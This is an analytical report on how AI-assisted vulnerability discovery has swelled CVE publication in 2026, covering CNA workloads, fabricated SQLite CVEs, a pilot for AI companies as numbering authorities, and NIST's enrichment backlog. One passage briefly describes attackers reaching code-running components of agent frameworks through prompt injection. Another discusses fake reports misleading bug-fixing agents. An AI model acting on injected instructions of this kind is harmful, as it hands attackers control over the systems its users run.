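The timing of the growth fits AI discovery well. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws without human help, and gave about 40 organisations early access so they could fix their software. OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Epoch AI counted the flaws of high or critical severity (a CVSS score of 7 or more) published by 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. It chose well-known organisations to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. Before the announcement, these organisations had never published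 more than about 490 such flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July.

Some individual suppliers show the same pattern. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that the Apache Software Foundation had increased its output of CVE Records by more than 170%. Apache had early access to Mythos Preview. VulnCheck also cites a flaw that a researcher found with AI assistance in Apache's ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications.

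Epoch reasonably cautions that part of the spike may come from greater interest in looking for bugs. That interest is hard to separate from the effect of AI, since the new models are presumably a large part of why it grew.

The extra records do not seem to be mostly trivial, since average severity rises in Epoch's data. Flaws of high or critical severity made up 41% of records in 2025 and 50% in 2026. The share of critical flaws alone rose from 8% to 11%, whereas Trend Micro reports that it has roughly halved. The two sources may use different scores or periods. Epoch uses the CNA's own score where there is one, so its figures also depend on how CNAs rate the flaws they publish.

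### Google's comparison of AI-found flaws with the rest

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Its monthly count of disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Epoch's count nearly tripled over the same period, from 4,275 to 12,252. The counts may differ because Google and Epoch assign flaws to months differently.

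Google's researchers compared the flaws that AI had probably discovered with the others. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws and 69% of the others as low risk on its own scale.

The researchers attribute the severity of the flaws AI finds mostly to the choice of targets, rather than to AI being better than people at finding serious ones. Research programmes tend to point AI agents at infrastructure and at code that guards important privileges. A human team with the same assignment might find a similar mix.

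The study also explains why any direct count of the flaws AI finds will be too low. One reason is the missing tag. Another is that cloud providers often fix flaws AI has found in their own services without requesting a CVE ID, so those flaws aren't added to the list.

### From finding to record

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, by Ben Edwards, examines why CVE totals had not risen as much as reports of AI's abilities suggested. Edwards answers that publishing a CVE Record is "a deeply human process". Someone has to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability and which reports to handle first, and each CNA has limited time. A model that finds ten times as many flaws therefore doesn't produce ten times as many records, at least not right away.

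Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for its own search of open-source software that illustrate this. By 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |
| CVE Records issued | 230 |

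The stages aren't a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check. Six firms do this check by reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report. They confirmed 94% of the findings they examined, so few were false alarms. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that many confirmed flaws remain unreported because nobody has had time to report them. Maintainers then decide whether to issue an advisory. Another 503 findings have an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub, and some of those also have a CVE Record.

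These figures support Edwards but weaken the case that AI explains the surge. The 230 records are about 0.25% of those CNAs published from January to October. Even if all 5,087 reports had become records, they would have made up less than 6%. If AI is behind most of the excess, most of the flaws it finds must come from other sources, such as suppliers who search their own code, competing AI tools and independent researchers. That is plausible, because Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview had already helped identify more than 10,000 serious flaws. But nobody has traced the excess records to their discoverers.

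The delay also means the total could keep rising for some time after AI tools stop finding many new flaws. Anthropic's queue alone holds tens of thousands of candidates.

### Other reasons for the growth

CNAs have changed the size of the list before, for reasons unrelated to AI. When Linux became a CNA in February 2024, it began assigning IDs to thousands of bug fixes that its developers were copying into older versions. Epoch treats this as a source of noise in its figures for 2024 and 2025. It probably explains a good part of the 40% growth in 2024, even though Linux had not suddenly become less secure.

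Edwards also fitted a statistical model to the monthly totals since 2017. The best fit put a change in the rate of growth in October 2022, too early for AI to have caused it. He then examined each of the 100 most prolific CNAs. Only 24 had measurably speeded up in the previous 18 months, and the others had held steady or declined. Two of the fastest growers, VulnCheck and VulnDB, had been accelerating ever since they began publishing, so a wave of AI reports could not have been the cause. Edwards objects to analysts who select a group of CNAs, add up their totals and declare an AI spike. His objection seems to apply to Epoch's 21 organisations, although Epoch's total for all CNAs also rises steeply after April. Edwards seems to have written before the steepest part of that rise.

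The growing number of CNAs must add some records, as the website Zero Day Clock points out in its chart notes, but it can't explain much of the jump in 2026. The programme had more than 450 CNAs in October 2025 and 502 at the end of March 2026, an increase of roughly a tenth. The number of records published in October quadrupled between 2025 and 2026. New CNAs could have caused that only if each published far more records than established CNAs do.

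A few large CNAs could have caused the growth by changing how they work. Gamblin's May update attributed the early overshoot almost entirely to two organisations that had greatly scaled up their work. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that by June FIRST was listing AI-assisted discovery as one of three causes, along with a 449% increase over the previous year at GitHub. But GitHub assigns IDs for many of the open-source projects it hosts. If AI tools find more flaws in those projects, GitHub will publish more records, and the increase will look like a change at one CNA. Treating GitHub's growth and AI discovery as competing explanations may therefore understate AI's effect.

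AI-assisted discovery probably accounts for most of the growth since April 2026 but little of the growth before 2025. It explains the timing of the recent growth, its concentration among suppliers with access to the new models and the rise in severity better than anything else does. To calculate a precise percentage, CNAs would have to record how each flaw was found, and someone would have to decide whether a flaw counts as found by AI when a person used a chatbot for part of the work.

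### How many of the flaws attackers use

Google observed attackers exploiting only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. The number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 (about 10.5 a month) to 141 in those eight months (about 18 a month), according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*. The low percentage gives some support to Gamblin's view that volume is not the same as risk, but the increase in exploited flaws is a reason not to be complacent. The percentage is also likely to rise, because attackers had had little time to exploit the flaws disclosed in August.

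Flaws that attackers used before the supplier knew of them rose only from 8 a month to 11. Google's researchers therefore think most of the growth comes from flaws that already had a patch, and they suggest that attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. In one case, an AI research agent called Hacktron found the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

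Published exploitation rates vary widely. According to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws, the same share as for other flaws. That is more than five times Google's rate. Google counts what its own analysts observe, while other counts rely on catalogues that collect evidence from many sources. Zero Day Clock combines several such catalogues and has 674 new listings for the first eight months of 2026, against Google's 141. It does not calculate a rate by dividing listings by new records, largely because the growing number of CNAs has added records but not listings. VulnCheck's comparison is still useful because it applies one standard to both groups.

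### Flaws in AI products

AI products themselves contribute only a small part of the growth. Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Those 2026 disclosures are under 3% of the records that Epoch counts for January to August 2026. Even if AI products had no recorded flaws in early 2025, they could account for only about 6% of the increase between the two years.

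Trend Micro counted 2,130 AI-related CVEs for 2025, a figure Black Kite cites, while Google's figures imply fewer than 600 for that year. Trend Micro has also published a total of 6,086, which presumably covers several years. It classed 363 of these as agentic and attributed 102 to servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Both companies sell security products, and each decides for itself what to count.

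Those decisions can easily change a total severalfold. If a graphics chip's driver has a memory error, one analyst might count the flaw as AI-related because the chip can train language models, while another might not because it can also run video games. The same problem arises with a website plug-in that includes a chatbot, or a general programming library popular with AI developers. Searching descriptions for words such as "AI" and "model" would catch some irrelevant records and miss flaws in products whose descriptions never mention AI. Maugeri (2025) used a classification that avoids some of this confusion. It divides CVEs into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain (such as an error in a library that loads models) and those that involve adversarial AI (such as an attack that manipulates a model's behaviour).

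Definitions affect the exploitation figures too. Expel, another security vendor, found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of AI-related CVEs, about 18 times Google's figure of 0.23% for all software. This doesn't show that AI products are 18 times as likely to be attacked, because "evidence of exploitation" might mean a confirmed break-in or something much weaker, and an analyst who counts only prominent AI products will be counting products that interest attackers more than average.

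Google has the most recent count for agents. Half of the AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, or more than 750, were in agent orchestration frameworks such as Flowise and Langflow, which people use to build agents by linking models, tools and data into a workflow. This is about twice Trend Micro's total for agentic flaws, although the categories may not match. Another 212 were in software that runs models and serves their answers, such as vLLM and Ollama. Nearly a quarter of those came from two old problems in web software: connections that required no login, and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting other machines.

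Many of the flaws in agent frameworks are probably just as familiar. Some frameworks include components that run code, and Google's researchers found attackers reaching them either by prompt injection or by supplying a specially made workflow file. The file attack doesn't involve misleading a model. With prompt injection, the damage still depends on a component that runs whatever code it receives, and a programmer can restrict that component. So a count of flaws in agent products is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. The 29 records that CIRCL lists under the weakness type for prompt injection are closer to a count of behavioural failures, but they leave out EchoLeak.

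## Whether CVE assignment can keep up

CNAs published three times as many CVE Records in November 2026 as in April, so they can issue CVE numbers faster than they used to. The slow part is the human checking before they issue a number. A CNA with too many reports can keep up only by checking them badly, which makes the monthly totals look better than checking them properly would.

### Between a report and a number

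A CNA first has to establish that the flaw exists. This is fairly quick when the report comes with a proof of concept (an input or short program that triggers the flaw), because someone can run it. People who write reports with AI sometimes send pages of text instead. Stig Palmquist, of the Perl software archive CPAN, told the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 that the length alone can make a valid finding harder to assess. Some reports also cite files or functions that the product does not contain. Jessy Ayala, of the University of California, Irvine, is developing a triage tool called MINT that checks for this before a maintainer spends time on the report.

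Someone also has to work out who is responsible for the flawed code. Suppose an AI tool examines a payroll program and finds a memory error in the part that opens images. The payroll company may have copied that part from an open-source library whose author abandoned it years ago, and a hundred other products may contain the same copy. No CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) obviously covers the library, so the request goes to a CNA of Last Resort (CNA-LR). Daniel Larson, of CISA, said at the forum that AI tools were finding flaws in dependencies and abandoned projects like this one. If an owner turns up later, the CNA-LR may have to hand over the record.

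Duplicates are another problem, because two people who point similar models at the same code may well find the same flaw and describe it differently. Ken Williams, of Broadcom, said companies find flaws themselves and then receive the same ones from outsiders months later. Even a single finder can miss duplicates among its own reports. Anthropic says in *About this dashboard* that three of its totals fell between October and November 2026 because many findings it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. A CNA that compares reports from strangers is unlikely to catch duplicates more reliably.

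Finally, the staff of a CNA-LR usually know less about a product than the people who made it, so they wait for the supplier to confirm the flaw. A supplier with its own backlog of reports may not answer before the finder's deadline for going public. The CNA-LR then has to decide whether to assign a CVE ID with incomplete information, or let people discuss the flaw without a common name for it. Larson described growing queues, but the forum's notes do not give their length, so it is hard to say how far behind the CNA-LRs are.

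At least one CNA has combined several flaws into one record, citing rising volume and efficiency, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August. This saves the CNA time but makes more work for everyone who uses the record. If one ID covers three flaws and attackers are exploiting one of them, a defender can't tell from the ID which one it is. By 2 September, the CVE Program recorded, the Board planned to replace "should" with "must" in the rules on giving each flaw its own ID, and to introduce penalties up to removal from the programme. The stricter rule would improve the data, but it would also give an overloaded CNA more records to write.

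### What people at the forum reported

The CVE Program held the forum online on 30 July, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Bob Lord and Jay Jacobs ran its live survey, which hundreds of participants answered. Of those who answered, 49% worked on receiving and validating reports, 44% worked on assigning or publishing CVE IDs, and some did both.

Respondents strongly agreed that AI had increased their workload but were divided on whether automation had reduced it. Researchers who look for flaws were generally positive about automation, while open-source maintainers tended to report little relief. In written comments, people described tenfold increases in reports, backlogs and burnout. Some said AI had made it quicker to draft CVE descriptions, reproduce flaws and find the right person to contact. A minority had seen no meaningful change.

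Many participants said the quality of reports had declined, while others said it had recently improved, with clearer writing and better proofs of concept. Both could be right, since several participants noticed that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong ones now looked professional. A CNA could once reject many invalid reports after reading a paragraph, but now it has to test their claims. A few participants said the share of useful reports had risen while their backlog still grew.

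This is weak evidence about CNAs in general, because people who sign up for a four-hour forum on AI and vulnerability discovery are likely to have a problem or a strong opinion. The notes also don't include how many people reported a tenfold increase. Lord and Jacobs asked participants to answer from direct experience rather than from what they had read on social media, which helps a little. They called the exercise a beta test, and the CVE Program plans a wider survey.

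A tenfold increase in reports to many CNAs is compatible with the published totals, even though monthly CVE Records did not double between April and July. If reports did increase that much, most of the extra ones must have been false, duplicates or still waiting for attention.

### Fifty-four flaws that did not exist

Three days before the forum, on 27 July, MITRE published CVE-2026-51297, one of a batch of records that described serious flaws in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside phones, browsers and a great many other programs. The details came from a newly created repository on GitHub. Afek Berger, of the security company JFrog, examined 55 advisories from the account behind it. As Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports, 54 were complete fabrications and one contained a real bug with unverified details. (Not all 55 had become published CVE Records.)

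Berger tested six of the SQLite flaws by reading the source code, building the official releases and running each advisory's proof of concept with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the proofs of concept worked. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has 2,706 lines in the version it named. Another located the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added about two years after that version came out. A third listed a later release as having fixed a file that hadn't changed.

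Anyone with the source code could have found these mistakes in minutes. Several organisations handled the records before they reached users, and none of them had to look:

| Step | What could have stopped the fakes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A working proof of concept | MITRE's public form accepted a description without one |
| Assignment | A question to SQLite's developers | MITRE did not contact them |
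| NVD entry | An analyst's review | The NVD copied the record automatically |
| CISA's added data | A comparison with the source code | CISA endorsed the critical ratings |
| Linux distributors | The same comparison | Red Hat rated one fake 10 out of 10, but a Fedora packager checked another and found no flaw |

Richard Hipp, who created SQLite, confirmed that MITRE had not tried to contact the project's developers. He complained in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE seemed to accept a CVE from anybody without validation but demanded validation to take one down. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, was more sympathetic. He explained in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) that CNAs that assign CVE numbers to flaws in other people's code work on an "honor system". They trust the requester to have checked the facts because they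 often lack the money, software or access to do it themselves.

Berger says the NVD also rated the flaws as critical, but the NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-51302* has no score from NIST. The NVD displays other organisations' scores as well as its own, so the 9.8 that Berger saw there may have been CISA's. Readers could easily assume from a score on a government page that somebody had examined the flaw. Three of the six records also had a CPE name for SQLite 3.41.0, so scanners could raise alerts about them.

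The first person known to have caught the problem was Petr Khartskhaev, who maintains the SQLite package for Fedora, a version of Linux. The CVE system depends on readers like him. On 28 July Red Hat's security team opened a ticket, Nair (2026), *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, to ask whether Fedora was affected. Khartskhaev closed it less than five hours later as "completely bogus". He noticed that the line numbers in the report matched the latest SQLite code, not the older version it named. Whoever made the fakes had probably given a model the current code and then attached the wrong version to its output.

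Hipp warned the public on 29 July and Berger published on 30 July. Another fake, CVE-2026-51294, entered the NVD at 17:16 UTC that day, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51294* (2026), while the CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled discovery was still in session.

MITRE withdrew the records on 31 July. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51297 (GCVE-0-2026-51297)* (2026) puts the withdrawal at 14:34 UTC, and the NVD followed 42 minutes later. A SUSE data file from 1 August still rated the non-existent flaw as "important". Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300*, a page about another of the fakes, opens by stating that "a flaw was found in SQLite" and then explains that the flaw is fictitious. Coopersmith thought MITRE had rejected the whole batch, in which case the one real bug may have lost its number too.

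The evidence that AI wrote the advisories is weaker than the evidence that they were false. Berger ran them through GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, but such detectors make mistakes. Still, the errors look like a language model's, and inventing 54 flaws in this much detail would have taken a person a lot of work.

Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, suggests that fake reports are most likely to harm AI agents that fix bugs automatically. An agent might search for a function named in a fake report, fail to find it and change unrelated code instead. This worry is reasonable, but a model also helped expose the fakes. Hipp reports that the Linux company SUSE ran many of them through Claude, which concluded that they were fabricated. An agent with access to the source code can check a report against it if instructed to do so.

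Fifty-four fake records are very few compared with the thousands that CNAs publish each month. They also concerned SQLite, one of the most widely used programs in the world, so several competent people looked at them within days. A fake flaw in an obscure library could stay in the register for years because nobody would care enough to disprove it. The speed of the SQLite correction is therefore little guide to how many false records remain.

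SQLite could gain control over its own records by becoming a CNA. When somebody suggested this, Hipp replied, "Yikes, that's a lot of process."

### AI companies as numbering authorities

AI companies find flaws in bulk, so letting them assign the CVE IDs themselves would reduce MITRE's workload. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, then the head of CISA's vulnerability response branch, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Johannes Kaspar Clos, of ENISA, named Anthropic as a potential CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

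The terms of the resulting trial are in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. It lasts six months and ends with a formal review, after which the programme may extend, change or stop it. A participating company must supply reproducible evidence for each flaw, have a person validate it, and identify the product by its repository or download. Where feasible, the company should also offer a fix. Three rules limit what it may number:

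1. If the supplier is a CNA, or the programme's list of partners names it under another CNA, the AI company must not assign an ID.
2. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless its terms and conditions make this impossible.
3. The company must tell the supplier that it can get an ID from any CNA it likes. If the supplier is not a CNA and no other CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the ID and publish the record itself.

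The company must also leave some real flaws without a CVE ID. For example, a model might discover that a hostile file would crash a program meant to read only files its owner has made. Nothing technical prevents somebody from putting that program on a website where strangers can upload files. But if the supplier doesn't support that use, or if the use has no meaningful security relevance in practice, the company should not assign an ID. This rule should keep out many findings that are correct but useless. However, the finder has to know how people use the product, and outsiders often know least about that.

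Neither the pilot document nor the CVE Board's minutes for 19 August and 2 September list any participants, and there are no published results. The Board was still discussing the terms in August, so a six-month trial would probably not reach its review until early 2027. According to the 19 August minutes, people had raised concerns about the pilot's purpose and wording. The Board replied that the pilot works within existing rules, and asked a small group to look at scope, duplicates and who gets credit for a discovery.

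These conditions are stricter than the ones MITRE applied to the SQLite requests. A participant would have had to reproduce each flaw and write to Hipp, and either step would have stopped the fakes. The pilot would also take some requests out of the CNA-LRs' queues, leaving their staff more time for the rest.

But the gain in capacity is probably modest. Human review already limits how fast Anthropic can report flaws, and becoming a CNA would not give the company more reviewers or give maintainers more time to write patches. If a company responds by reviewing less carefully, many false findings could quickly get through. If Anthropic's whole queue had the same share of false findings as the part that outside firms have reviewed, about 2,200 candidates would be false, which is 40 times the number of fakes in the JFrog case. The pilot requires human validation, but not by someone outside the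 company.

A company in this position finds the flaw, judges whether it is real and publishes the official record. It also sells the model it used to find the flaw, so it has some reason to prefer long lists of flaws and high severity scores. The scope rules prevent it from overruling Microsoft or any other supplier that is a CNA, so it has the most power over suppliers that are not CNAs, many of which are small open-source projects. The 72 hours could pass while a volunteer is away for a long weekend.

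The short deadline could also help attackers. Maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. If a company published every record on the fourth day, it would publicise flaws that nobody had fixed. The pilot tells participants to notify suppliers before disclosure and to minimise avoidable exposure, so the 72-hour rule allows them to publish but doesn't require it. Two of the most useful things for the review to measure would be how often participants use that permission and how many of their records a supplier later disputes.

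### One sponsor

The CNAs depend on MITRE, and MITRE's work depends on a contract with CISA. In April 2025 the programme came close to shutting down, as Computer Weekly's *Amid uncertainty, Armis becomes newest CVE numbering authority* reported a week later. Most CNAs pay their own staff, so they could have kept investigating flaws for a while. But they would have had no secretariat to run the shared register, and suppliers without a CNA would have lost MITRE as their last resort.

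A year later Cerkovnik told a conference that "contracts and funding for the CVE program are secure" and that funding had never been an issue. Cerkovnik declined to give specifics. The Department of Homeland Security was technically in a shutdown at the time, which complicated CISA's spending decisions. The assurance may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it without a funding amount or end date.

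In June 2026, supporters of the CVE programme were preparing an amendment to the 2027 US defence bill that would write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). This would make it harder for the agency to withdraw, but Congress would still have to fund the work each year.

Because CVE depends on one sponsor, it also depends on a few of that sponsor's officials. Cerkovnik sat on the CVE Board and took part in its discussions of the AI pilot and of bundled records. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that Cerkovnik was leaving CISA. A month earlier, CISA had published a plan to improve the quality of CVE data. Starks (2026) reported, in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that experts were sceptical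 because the plan did not deal with software identifiers and CISA had not released the baseline figures. Without those figures, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the plan is working.

### Other registers and other numbers

The Luxembourg project GCVE is partly a response to this dependence. Each of its numbering authorities includes its own number in every ID it issues, so two authorities can never issue the same ID, and they don't have to request IDs from a central body. GCVE treats the existing CVE list as authority 0, so CVE-2026-51297 is also GCVE-0-2026-51297. If MITRE's contract lapsed, the other authorities could keep issuing IDs.

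GCVE (2026) has also published a format for labelling AI's part in a record. An authority can state whether AI assisted with, enriched or generated a description, which model it used, and whether a person reviewed all, some or none of the result. A reader could then treat an unreviewed description with suspicion. But the label is optional, and someone who invents flaws is unlikely to disclose that a model wrote the descriptions. The label would be more useful for honest CNAs that use AI to get through their queues.

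The European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which ENISA runs, is a more conventional alternative. It collects information from the CVE list and other sources and also gives each entry an EUVD number. ENISA is also seeking a senior role in the CVE Program, so it evidently wants a European base within the common system rather than a rival to it.

Neither register would have kept out the SQLite fakes. Both import CVE Records, so both carried at least one of the fakes. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294* mentions an ENISA entry for that flaw with a severity score of 0.0. Having more registers protects against one sponsor failing, but it doesn't add people who can tell whether a flaw is real.

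They also make flaws more work to track. A translated CVE number such as GCVE-0-2026-51297 does little harm, because a program can convert it back. But if two authorities independently number the same flaw, then until someone notices, a company may assign two teams to one repair, or a scanner may report the flaw twice. CNAs already have this problem with duplicates, although here no single organisation would be responsible for solving it.

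Overlapping records already cause a small-scale counting problem. Some of Anthropic's findings have both a CVE Record and a GitHub advisory, so anyone counting the flaws with a public record must first match the entries one by one.

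## Whether NVD enrichment can keep up

The NVD fell behind in February 2024, two years before the surge in AI-discovered flaws, because most of its analysts stopped work. In 2025 a new team nearly kept pace with incoming records but never cleared the backlog. In 2026 CVE records arrived faster than that team could process them, and NIST stopped trying to enrich every one. Better management could probably have prevented the 2024 failure, but not the one in 2026.

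### How the backlog began

NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment. It awarded the work under an authority reserved for small businesses, and a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that NIST's managers knew as early as July 2022 that the firm could not compete for the renewal. They still had not replaced it by February 2024, about 19 months later.

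Money ran short at the same time because CISA did not renew its contribution of nearly $3.8 million. According to the Inspector General, the head of the division overseeing the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leadership transferred money for a new contract more than a month after enrichment effectively stopped. NIST awarded that contract in May 2024 but did not have a fully trained team until November.

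The stoppage is enough to explain the queue. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June 2024. Some accounts date that figure to February, when the queue was only starting to form. By Epoch AI's count, CNAs published an average of 3,300 records a month that year, so roughly 12,000 to 13,000 would have arrived between the lapse and June. Even at 2023's slower pace, a complete stoppage would have left 8,000 or 9,000 records waiting.

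NIST told the public little of this in the updates collected in its *National Vulnerability Database*. In April 2024 it attributed the backlog to growth in software and "a change in interagency support", among other factors, and did not mention the contract. In May it said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year in September. In November it called that estimate "optimistic" and explained that other organisations were supplying data in a format it could not import efficiently.

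### What the analysts could process

The September target was never realistic. To clear 13,000 old records in four months, analysts would have had to process about 3,250 of them a month on top of all the new ones, a total the Inspector General put at 6,200 a month. NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and a fully trained team that did nothing but enrichment could have processed only about 5,300.

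The target of 6,200 records a month allowed for about 2,950 new ones. At the estimated rate of 5,300 a month, a full, trained team would have reduced the backlog by about 2,350 a month and cleared it around the middle of November. The deadline was unrealistic, but NIST would have missed it by only about six weeks.

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, which it describes as 45% more than in any earlier year. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, calculates that this was 130% more than in 2024, so the 2024 total must have been about 18,300. With Epoch's counts of published records, these figures give a rough account of where the backlog came from:

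| Year | Published | Enriched | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 39,718 | about 18,300 | about 21,400 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | nearly 42,000 | about 5,800 |

The two shortfalls total about 27,200, close to the slightly more than 27,000 records the Inspector General found waiting at the end of 2025. The match is partly luck, because the sources don't count exactly the same things, but it suggests that almost four fifths of the backlog dated from 2024, the year of the lapse.

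The team could perhaps have enriched more records in 2025 too, when it averaged 3,500 a month, short of the estimated 5,300. At the higher rate it would have enriched all the new records and about 15,800 old ones, leaving a backlog of only a few thousand. NIST gave some analysts other work, such as answering emails and supporting a separate programme of security checklists. By the end of the year it had not set a new date for clearing the backlog.

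None of this would have been enough for late 2026. CNAs published 17,223 records in November, more than three times the estimated capacity. NIST would have needed a much larger team, a much faster method, or permission to leave most records unenriched.

### Where the analysts' time goes

Analysts spend about 80% of their time on two of the four enrichment activities, severity scoring and writing CPE statements, and more than half on CPE statements alone. If a product already has a name in NIST's dictionary, the analyst can use it and work out which versions are affected. Otherwise, someone has to create the name and compile a list of versions. Outsiders who want to add or correct a name have had to email NIST, where an analyst handles each request by hand. NIST is building a console that would let suppliers enter names themselves in a format NIST accepts.

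AI makes this part of the job harder and more frequent. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference in April that the number of CPE names was growing largely because of discovery tools based on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). One would expect this if the tools examine thousands of small projects that nobody had checked before. A flaw in a product that is new to the database takes longer to enrich than another flaw in Windows, so the analysts' workload may be growing faster than the number of records.

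Cutting back on severity scoring seemed easier, because by August 2025 nearly 80% of CNAs were supplying scores and CISA was scoring records that arrived without one. The Inspector General estimated that NIST could free about $800,000 over two years by scoring less, and noted that different people often score the same flaw differently. But if CPE takes over half of the time, scoring can take at most 30%. Dropping it completely would raise the estimated capacity from 5,300 records a month to no more than about 7,600, which is fewer than CNAs published in July.

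The duplicated work wasted a fairly small amount of money. When CISA started Vulnrichment in May 2024, it invited NIST to issue a joint statement, but NIST didn't take part. The two agencies used the same contractor and often did the same work on the same record. Sometimes CISA published its work while an NVD analyst was still working on that record. The Inspector General counted at least 21,000 duplicated activities by the end of 2025 and put the cost to NIST at about $200,000, or less than $10 each.

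NIST could have used CISA's data to work through the backlog sooner. For a long time, NIST's internal system could not record who had supplied each field and required an analyst to complete every field before publication. CISA's work would have appeared under NIST's name, so NIST did not change its process until March 2025, after a final system update. Readers need to know where a score came from, but NIST left many records with no enrichment at all to avoid mislabelling some that it could have enriched.

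NIST's delays on exploited flaws are harder to excuse. The Inspector General examined 226 entries in CISA's KEV Catalog that NIST had not yet analysed when CISA listed them. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of these, about 77 flaws. NIST had told its analysts to handle KEV entries first but had not said how quickly, so the one-day standard was the Inspector General's own. The 226 entries arrived over almost two years, at about ten a month, and a team that handled thousands of records a month should have had time to enrich them within a day. NIST has since adopted one business day as its own goal.

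The Inspector General surveyed the people who had signed the 2024 open letter to Congress, and 75% of those who replied said they relied less on the NVD than before the backlog. The signatories were already critics, so this figure is a poor estimate of general opinion. Yet 80% agreed that the NVD offered data they could not get elsewhere.

### What NIST disputes

NIST accepted all six of the Inspector General's recommendations, including a strategic plan and a target date for clearing the backlog, but its lawyers objected to much of the reasoning. The Inspector General printed their objections in full with the final report.

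The lawyers complained that the Inspector General's draft ignored NIST's legal duties. Federal law directs NIST, for example, to "assign severity metrics" to known vulnerabilities in open-source software. The lawyers argued that scoring and CPE statements were therefore obligations that CISA did not share, and that CISA had duplicated NIST's work, not the other way round. The Inspector General replied that these laws never mention the NVD and generally don't specify how NIST should run it. NIST weakened the lawyers' case in its own technical comments by conceding that the law may not require a separate score for every flaw and that producing one was "no longer sustainable".

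The argument about money is stronger. Congress and other agencies, not the NVD's managers, control much of what NIST can spend. NIST's budget for laboratory programmes fell by about $20 million between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, when CISA's contribution also ended. NIST says the division asked for more money and received one-off sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, each well below what CISA had paid. NIST's account contradicts the claim that the division chief was unwilling to ask, unless the requests came after the work had stopped. The Inspector General kept the claim in the final report.

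NIST also blamed bad timing, saying the contract lapsed just as AI was spreading and more vulnerabilities were being discovered, but this explains little. Submissions did rise in 2024, though a good part of the increase probably came from the Linux kernel project assigning CVE numbers to its bug fixes. The rise also didn't cause the contract to lapse.

The Inspector General seems to have misread one of NIST's figures. The report puts the number of unique NVD users at about 300,000 over 30 days, but NIST's comment gave an average of 301,505 unique visitors per day for the same period. The database may therefore have far more users than the report suggests.

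### The rules of April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped aiming to enrich every record in the NVD. The NVD's dashboard then showed 33,537 records awaiting or undergoing analysis. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Booth said at the conference, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. NIST now prioritizes flaws in CISA's KEV Catalog, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software. It aims to enrich those in the KEV Catalog within one business day. Executive Order 14028 of 2021 defines critical software broadly. The term covers software that runs with elevated privileges, has direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources, controls access to data, performs a function critical to trust, or operates outside normal trust boundaries, as well as software that depends directly on such a component.

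All other records get the status "Not Scheduled", and NIST handles requests for them as resources allow. It may still add its own severity score if the CNA's looks wrong. When someone changes a record after enrichment, NIST now rechecks it only if it knows the change matters.

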